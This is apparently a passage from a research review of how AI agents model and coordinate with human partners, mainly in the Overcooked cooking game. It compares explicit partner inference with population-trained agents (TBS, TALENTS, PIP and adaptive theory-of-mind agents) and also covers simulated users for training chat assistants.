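The researchers designed the animations to contain the kinds of mistake that their model includes, and they fitted its settings to the same judgements, although it kept its lead under most other settings. The study also measured agreement about goals, not the quality of help. More fundamentally, a list of possible mistakes, like a list of goals, can be incomplete. This one omits habit, since a person who always drives to work by the same route out of habit is not planning badly, slipping or confusing goals.

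Learning people's mistakes from their behaviour is hard too. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer who prefers the simplest overall explanation cannot use the same data to infer both a person's goals and how that person makes choices. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose, and an observer can't tell which from the moves alone.

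### Stress tests of trained cooks

An agent can have a good average score and still fail badly in unusual situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a method from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for cases likely to break a program. Each test puts the agent, which plays a cook, in a situation where the right response is obvious, and checks whether it responds that way within a time limit.

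In some tests, the agent must handle a situation in the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. In others, it must handle a partner's behavior, such as insisting on delivering a soup while the agent blocks the way. A third group requires memory, because the agent must notice that its partner has stopped moving or is acting at random, and take over the work.

The researchers trained many agents with memory, using cloned humans, planners with adjustable habits or a mixture as partners. None scored above 65%. To check that the tests were reasonable, they also ran a hand-written planner at its most capable settings. It scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests.

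This is some of the most direct evidence that a hand-built planner can be more robust than a trained network, but it does not show that inferring mental states was the reason. The planner had no memory of its partner, so it passed most of the memory tests without working out what kind of partner it had. Its advantage probably came from planning sensibly in any situation. The people who wrote the planner also wrote the tests, and they expected it to score lower on average than the trained agents.

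Varied partners did not reliably help. Training with a population of cloned humans rather than one improved both the test results and the average score. Training with a population of planners usually made no difference or made the results worse, perhaps because the planners differed so much that the network could not learn to work with them all. Starting games from situations in recordings of real people improved robustness, but the average score stayed the same or fell, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have rejected the change.

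*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports that agents generally scored lower with the 40 human players than with other agents, and attributes this to differences in the players' experience. Scores with simulated partners can therefore overstate how well an agent will do with people.

Another approach is to search for difficult partners during training. Knott and colleagues point out that an unrestricted adversary is useless for this because it could stand in front of the serving counter. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines an adversary with a generative model of partners. The adversary makes a single choice regardless of the state of the game, so it cannot obstruct the cook from one moment to the next.

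### What the person experiences

Most of the evidence on people receiving bad help comes from studies of trained agents. In the studies by Hong and colleagues and by Ghosal and colleagues, people only supplied data, and no robot acted on the resulting mistakes. The typical failures of explicit models are therefore partly predictions based on how the models work.

When an explicit model is missing a goal or its $\beta$ is too high, the robot confidently gives the wrong help. It misreads the person and commits early to a specific action, such as fetching the tomato while the person is still on the way to the cucumber. A trained agent can make a similar-looking mistake, such as putting an onion in a tomato soup, but it would have done the same with any partner.

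Trained agents are especially prone to getting stuck in fixed routines. When Gessler and colleagues left plates on counters, even the agent that had trained with a partner cloned from human behavior stalled. In *PopGen*'s tests with scripted partners, the Fictitious Co-Play cook put no onions in the pots, and scooping soup made up 62% of the jobs it completed. Putting onions in pots made up 68% of the CoMeDi cook's completed jobs, and scooping soup made up 6%. Planners can also get stuck, so Knott and colleagues' planner has a hand-written rule that makes it act at random for a while when this happens.

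Bland help is harder to notice, because a person can make up for an agent that does little, and the team can still score well. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, looked for it by counting how often one player's action made the other's possible. An exchange counts if a person puts an onion on the middle counter and the agent picks it up and cooks it, but not if they just pass the onion back and forth. Leading trained agents had few such exchanges with people, and often failed to respond when a partner tried to start one. Teams with high scores did not necessarily cooperate more.

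Working separately can mean a lower score than cooperating would earn, though it is not always a failure and some people may prefer it. In Counter Circuit, HSP was the only agent in Yu and colleagues' study that could pass onions over the counter from either side. Its teams scored about 20 points more than those with the next best agent, equal to one extra soup per game. Biswas and colleagues also report that, in early experiments, including their measure in training led to more exchanges without lowering the score.

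Explicit models can also produce bland behaviour. If $\beta$ is too low, the robot stays unsure for a long time and keeps choosing actions that suit every goal, such as clearing the counter. The static generalist in the signalling game acted similarly by passing in every round, but more evidence would never have changed what it did.

People also hide an agent's failures by adapting to it. Yu and colleagues included free exploration in their study because players told to score as high as possible may just follow the agent's strategy. They also slowed the agents down, because people in earlier trials disliked partners that worked so fast that there was little left for them to do.

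### Warning signs

The robot that expected a tomato had evidence that something was wrong. Six steps past the tomato have a probability of $0.27^6$, or about 0.0004, under either goal on its list. If the person chose left or right at random, the probability would be about 0.016, or 41 times higher. When random behaviour explains a person's actions much better than every goal on the list, the list or the rule is probably wrong.

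The spare "something else" entry described earlier makes this comparison automatically. The table starts after the first three steps and gives this entry a prior of 0.05.

| Steps past the tomato | Tomato, no spare entry | Tomato, with spare entry | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The robot can respond to the warning by asking what the person wants or by waiting. But the warning comes late, and it would not come at all if the cucumber lay right beside the tomato, because every step would be fully consistent with the person wanting the tomato.

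Ghosal and colleagues' simulations show that a wrong account of behaviour can also go unnoticed. When the simulated person was extremely optimistic, no possible reward explained their behaviour well, so a check for low likelihood would have detected the error. When the person was extremely short-sighted, nearly every reward explained their behaviour well, so the check would have found nothing, even though the robot could not identify the true reward. The robot's belief might at least remain spread over many rewards, which would be a reason to ask the person.

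Some trained agents could support a similar check. E3T's prediction module and Zhang and colleagues' network both predict what happens next, so a program could watch for a partner whose actions repeatedly differ from the predictions. However, Zhang and colleagues' network predicted people less accurately when they played badly, so frequent prediction errors might only mean that the person is a beginner. Many agents also learn to estimate their future reward. Rewards that stay below the estimate could be a warning, but a slow partner would cause that too.

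A population can even contain something like the spare entry, such as the untrained partners in Fictitious Co-Play. In theory, an ideal agent that met a tomato lover would conclude that its partner was untrained, since no trained partner in its population behaves that way. It would then cook alone, which in Distant Tomato means making onion soup. The agent would spoil the meal despite having recognized that the person was unusual, and nobody could see that it had recognized this without training a probe. None of these studies tested whether such a signal could warn a person, or make a trained agent stop and ask, before the agent did any harm.

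## Methods that combine trained partners with explicit inference

An agent that trains with a varied population has to learn, from one reward, both to tell partners apart and to play well with each kind. Several recent methods separate these skills. Simulated partners supply the hypotheses about what a stranger might be like, as the list of goals does in an explicit partner model, and an inference step works out during the game which of them the stranger resembles. PopGen also builds its population from a list of behaviours, but its cook is never given the list and so can't use it during play.

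### Choosing a specialist

Ni and colleagues, who used a signalling game to show how a single trained agent can settle into a static generalist, built such a method for Overcooked, called Theory-of-Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS). It first trains a pool of ten pairs of cooks in self-play. Each cook gets random bonuses or penalties for events such as picking up a plate, so the pairs learn to divide the work in different ways.

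TBS then groups the pairs by how well they play when they swap partners. If $J_{AB}$ is the score of the first cook from pair A with the second cook from pair B, the similarity of the two pairs is

$$\frac{J_{AB}+J_{BA}}{J_{AA}+J_{BB}}$$

Suppose the original pairs score 200 and 160. The similarity is 0.75 if the swapped teams score 150 and 120, and 0.1 if they score 20 and 16. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs without a preset number of groups. In a kitchen called Large Room, it sorted the ten pairs into three groups. TBS trains a specialist for each group that is a best response to that group alone.

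The agent also needs a way to recognise which group a stranger belongs to. For this, TBS trains networks with memory to predict how the partner will next use the "interact" button, which the paper calls the partner's intention. There are 11 such uses, such as putting an onion in a pot. Telling apart the individual pots, piles and counters brings the number to 44. One network per group learns from games with that group's cooks, and a general network learns from games with all of them. During a game, the agent adds up the differences between each group's predictions and the general ones:

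$$D_i=\sum_{t}\sum_{j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(c^{\,i}_t[j]\,\Vert\,c^{\,\mathrm{all}}_t[j]\big)$$

Here $c^{\,i}_t[j]$ is the probability that group $i$'s network gives to intention $j$ at step $t$, $c^{\,\mathrm{all}}_t[j]$ is the general network's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the general network gives a probability of 0.9 to fetching an onion, a group whose network gives it 0.8 adds 0.04 to its total, and a group whose network gives it 0.2 adds 1.36. The agent starts with a specialist picked at random, then at every step chooses the one whose group has the lowest total.

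The partner's actual actions affect this sum only through the history that the networks take as input. An ideal general network would predict roughly the average of the groups' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so its output would move toward one group's prediction as evidence came in. Much of the inference therefore happens inside the general network, as implicit partner modelling, and the explicit step extracts the result. The general network learns by predicting what partners do, like the belief network in Zintgraf and colleagues' Treasure Hunt agent.

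Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven kitchens, once with agents that could see the whole kitchen and once with agents that could see only part of it. In both cases, TBS scored higher on average than a single best response to the same pool. It matched or beat the single best response in six kitchens with the full view and in all seven with the partial view. In Counter Circuit, the researchers also varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners and tested the agents with 25 unfamiliar ones. Both agents improved as the pool grew, and TBS improved more.

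TBS also had a higher average than a method that uses Bayes' rule to choose among specialists. But the Bayesian method was at least as good at picking the action that the test partner's original teammate would have taken, so playing well evidently requires more than copying that teammate.

These results have two limitations. The test partners were simulated cooks trained with random bonuses, like those in the pool, so each probably resembled one of the groups. The paper also lists 40 million steps of practice for a best response, which would give an ensemble of three specialists three times as much practice as the single agent. The second limitation does not apply to the comparison with the Bayesian method, which also trained specialists.

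### Whether the intentions need names

Ni and colleagues repeated the experiment with shorter lists of 11 and 6 intentions, and with the game's six raw actions. Average scores over the seven kitchens were similar, though longer lists did slightly better than shorter ones, and named intentions slightly better than raw actions.

The names contributed little here because the agent only needs predictions that differ between groups to choose a specialist. Cooks who fetch different things usually also walk in different directions, so a predictor of footsteps can detect the difference without information about what the cook is fetching.

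The experiment is a weak test of whether an agent needs mental-state concepts in general, because the named intentions hardly count as mental states. The program takes each training label from what the cook next did with the button in a recorded game. This assumes that cooks never change their minds halfway or press the wrong key. The labels include no beliefs and no goals beyond the next item, so the experiment compares coarse predictions of behaviour with fine ones. Goals and beliefs should matter more when someone has moved the plates and the partner may not know, but none of the seven kitchens tests that.

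### Learned strategies and changing partners

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents TALENTS, which starts like GAMMA by compressing a cook's style into a few numbers, in this case eight. A network learns to predict the cook's next 50 actions from these numbers. An algorithm then sorts the styles into unnamed clusters. In each training episode, the partner comes from one cluster, and the agent receives that cluster's identity. One network learns to respond to all the clusters, with an adjustment for each that makes some actions more likely and others less.

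With a stranger, the agent has to find the cluster itself. Every cluster predicts the partner's next action, and the agent updates the clusters' weights by a rule called *fixed share*:

$$\tilde w_c\;\propto\;w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta},\qquad w'_c=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $p_c(a)$ is the probability that cluster $c$ gave to the action the partner took, $K$ is the number of clusters, and $\eta$ sets how strongly one action counts. With $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, this is Bayes' rule. A positive $\alpha$ keeps some weight on clusters that currently look wrong, in case the partner changes approach.

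Suppose a cook fetches onions for ten steps and then switches to serving. The "fetching" cluster assigns probability 0.8 to each of the first ten actions and 0.2 to each later one, and the "serving" cluster does the reverse. The table shows the belief in fetching, with $\eta=1$ and equal starting weights.

| Steps since the switch | Bayes' rule | Fixed share, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.999 | 0.93 |
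| 1 | above 0.999 | 0.75 |
| 2 | above 0.999 | 0.44 |
| 3 | above 0.999 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Bayes' rule takes eleven steps to favour serving, because it assumes that the partner's type never changes, so new evidence has to outweigh all the earlier evidence. Fixed share takes two steps, but it never becomes as certain, and a couple of odd actions can shift it towards the wrong type. The paper's own setting of $\alpha=0.4$ makes its memory very short. While the weights are nearly even, an action seen five steps ago counts for less than a tenth as much as the latest one.

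Fixed share has a guarantee about *tracking regret*, which is how much worse the agent's choices do than the best sequence of clusters that changes only a few times. The paper concludes that when a partner uses a completely new strategy, the agent will do no worse than a best response to the closest strategy from training. But the guarantee is about errors in predicting the partner, and the cluster that best predicts what a person does may not be the one with the most useful response.

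The researchers used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. All the agents trained using the same Fictitious Co-Play population, and the table gives their average scores with 12 unfamiliar simulated cooks.

| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
| GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 38 | 395 |
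| Single best response | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |

In Forced Coordination, the single agent won. The researchers suspect that many generated partners were too inept there for an agent training with them to earn much reward, and that the training scheme made this worse by favouring difficult partners. The single agent also did nearly as well as TALENTS in Ring (640 against 648) when its population consisted of cooks with built-in preferences, like the test partners. In an earlier version of the work, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), TALENTS averaged 431 over the four kitchens, GAMMA 323 and the single agent 195, but the single agent again won in Forced Coordination.

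The researchers isolated the updating rule by comparing TALENTS with a version that did not share weight between clusters. They replaced the partner halfway through a game, as in the swap test for populations. The version without sharing kept using the first partner's cluster and scored lower in the second half. This is good evidence that the inference step affects play, since the trained agent was otherwise the same.

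An agent may not need clusters to do well. In a preliminary comparison, E3T, which has no list of strategies, averaged 549 points, compared with 606 for TALENTS and 374 for GAMMA.

TALENTS also did well with people. In a study, 119 participants each played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with the single best response. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others (p < .05), and participants found it more fluent and trustworthy than the single best response. The study didn't include the version without weight sharing, so it can't show how much of the gain came from inference.

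### A partner who is out of sight

TALENTS can always compare its predictions with the partner's latest action, but a household robot often won't see that action because the person will be in another room. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the TALENTS kitchens so that each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself.

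A limited view also causes problems in training. Two cooks with different habits can look identical in a recording if the difference happened outside the visible area, so a generator like GAMMA's may merge them into one style. The researchers' method, PIP, first trains a "teacher" network that sees everything either cook could see. A second network, which sees only one cook's view, then learns to describe styles as the teacher does. PIP trains with the partners this second network generates.

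PIP's agent also has a separate memory for its partner, which it uses to predict which small region of the kitchen the partner is in now and will be in up to 20 steps later. It also predicts the partner's actions over the next nine steps and its general tendencies after that. The simulator supplies the correct answers during training. For location, the target puts 40% of the weight around the true position and 60% on places the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. This discourages the network from making overconfident predictions when the partner is out of sight.

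| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 249 | 78 | 25 | 126 |
| GOAT | 166 | 62 | 19 | 77 |
| GAMMA | 163 | 58 | 20 | 49 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 142 | 57 | 22 | 48 |
| E3T | 55 | 45 | 21 | 28 |

GOAT is GAMMA with an adversary that searches for difficult partners. The scores are averages across 12 unfamiliar simulated cooks. In Forced Coordination, the differences are too small to mean much.

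In the Open kitchen, the improved partner generator alone raised GAMMA's score from 163 to 182. Adding the location predictions to it raised the score to 213, adding the behaviour predictions instead raised it to 211, and adding both raised it to 249. The predictions without the improved generator scored only 183, so PIP needs both the generator and the predictions.

A larger network does not explain the gain, because enlarging GAMMA's memory to match lowered its score to 146. Making GAMMA predict its partner's location and action from its ordinary memory lowered the score further, to 89. Extra prediction had helped Zintgraf and colleagues' agent and Zhang and colleagues' network, but this result suggests that it can also interfere with learning to act. PIP separates prediction from learning to act by preventing the reward from changing the partner memory. The two designs also had different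 prediction targets, so the comparison doesn't prove that this separation caused PIP's higher score.

The researchers then blocked the signal from the partner memory to the rest of the trained agent, leaving everything else in place. The agent's choices changed most when the partner had been out of sight for a while, but less after a long absence, when little could still be inferred. Scores fell most with the partners that were hidden most often. This shows that the agent uses the information, which a probe cannot show. A stronger test would insert a false location and check whether the agent acted on it. Correcting PIP's displayed map of likely locations would barely affect the agent's behavior, because the agent acts on the memory behind the map and takes only a measure of uncertainty from the map itself.

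Sixty-six people, who also saw only their own surroundings, played two-minute games with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT. They averaged 476 points with PIP, 356 with GAMMA and 370 with GOAT, and 48 preferred PIP. The study included no planner with an explicit model of the partner.

PIP infers where its partner is and what it is likely to do. It does not represent what the partner has seen or wrongly believes, even though a limited view is what gives people false beliefs. Its training also requires every partner's true location, which a simulator can easily provide but which is hard to obtain in a home.

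### Matching how deeply a partner reasons

When two people meet in a narrow aisle, each may step aside because they expect the other to keep going, and they block each other again. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this problem with agents built on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024. An agent of depth 0 treats its partner as part of the environment. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0 and plans around the predicted action, and an agent of depth 2 assumes that its partner has depth 1.

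In one test, two agents choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and each get 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start with a failed round. Two agents of depth 1 each expect the other to change, so neither does, and they fail every round. The adaptive agent estimates its partner's depth instead of having a fixed depth itself. It predicts what a partner of each depth would do and counts the wrong predictions for each. One version always acts on the prediction for the depth with the fewest errors. The other picks a depth at random, and each error divides that depth's weight by $e$. The table also gives the average number of steps that pairs took to deliver a soup in a small symmetrical kitchen, with failures counted as 100 steps.

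| Pair | Points in the choosing game (of 75) | Steps to deliver a soup |
|---|---|---|
| Both depth 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Both depth 1 | 0 | 96 |
| Both depth 2 | 0 | 84 |
| Depths 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| Depths 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| Depths 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |
| Adaptive (fewest mistakes) and any fixed depth | 70–75 | 44–52 |
| Two adaptive agents (fewest mistakes) | 0 | 51 |
| Two adaptive agents (random choice) | 68 | 51 |

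Agents therefore benefit from reasoning one level apart, not from deeper reasoning by itself. The adaptive agent usually got one level apart from its partner within a few moves. In the choosing game, the version that follows the guess with the fewest mistakes failed completely when paired with a copy of itself, presumably because both agents revised their guesses in step. Adding a little randomness prevented this failure.

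Mu and colleagues also compared their agents with a planner and with a network trained in a co-trained population. In cross-play in the kitchen, the adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, the trained network 49, the planner 54 and the fixed-depth agents 56 to 65. Few studies directly compare explicit reasoning about a partner with population training, and in this one they performed almost equally well. However, the kitchen was small, and co-trained populations are a weak form of population training.

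The effect of matching depth also shrank when there was more than one good answer. With three options instead of two, and more randomness in the language model's choices, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66 points and matched pairs between 47 and 74. Matching depth may also matter less with people, since they are erratic too, but the study had no human participants.

### Language assistants and simulated users

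Developers of chat assistants have begun to use simulated partners much as Overcooked researchers do. A language model plays a user whose goal is hidden from the assistant, and the assistant learns from how well the conversation serves that goal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters by training copies of one small assistant, with three billion parameters, and changing only the simulator.

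The simplest simulator was a model instructed to act like a user. A second began each conversation with a real person's opening message, and a third also used random personas, such as an impatient user. The last was trained on a large collection of real users' messages. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on a benchmark of real requests and in a study with 283 people.

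| Simulated user in training | Wins on the benchmark | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55% | 51% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 60% | – |
| Role-play with varied personas | 61% | – |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68% | 58% |

Practice against the role-playing model did not measurably improve the assistant's performance with people. Adding personas hardly helped either. The assistant trained with personas won 51% of direct comparisons with the one trained on real opening messages, no better than chance. A larger role-playing model made no difference, while a larger simulator trained on real messages raised the benchmark figure to 75%.

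Strouse and colleagues found the reverse in Overcooked, where varied artificial partners were better to train with than a cloned human. One reason may be that a kitchen limits what any partner can sensibly do, whereas a user in a conversation can say almost anything. The personas were also all played by one model, which makes them a narrow population. The realistic simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and editing and disappeared in mathematics and coding, where understanding the user matters less. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) had already found that assistants perform worse with a simulated user trained on real ones than with an assistant prompted to play the user, so role-play also makes assistants look better than they are.

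Some newer simulators include a mental state for the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users that privately evaluate each reply. Their ratings matched human ratings better than prompted simulators' ratings did, and can be used as a reward to train an assistant. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulator partly on people's own reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the answer.

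*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in combining the two approaches. Its simulator keeps a written record of the simulated user's goals, values, mood and current concerns, which determines what the user says and is updated after every exchange. A second model, the "Oracle", reads the same record and writes the ideal reply. The assistant then learns to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone. The explicit model of the user exists only during training, so the finished assistant has to infer whatever it needs.

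After this training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gained 33 percentage points on a benchmark of following preferences that users had mentioned earlier. It also gained 13 points on questions about what a character in a story believes. Llama improved on such questions too, but OLMo got worse on both tasks in one of the two theory-of-mind benchmarks while improving on the other. A model can therefore get better at following a user's preferences without getting reliably better at reasoning about beliefs.

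The gains were measured against the same models before training, so we can't tell how much came from the Oracle's inside knowledge and how much from extra training. The training material also included questions about users' preferences, the kind of task on which the gains were largest. The simulator made up the record, so if real users' goals and moods change in ways it doesn't model, the Oracle will have taught the assistant to understand users unlike them.
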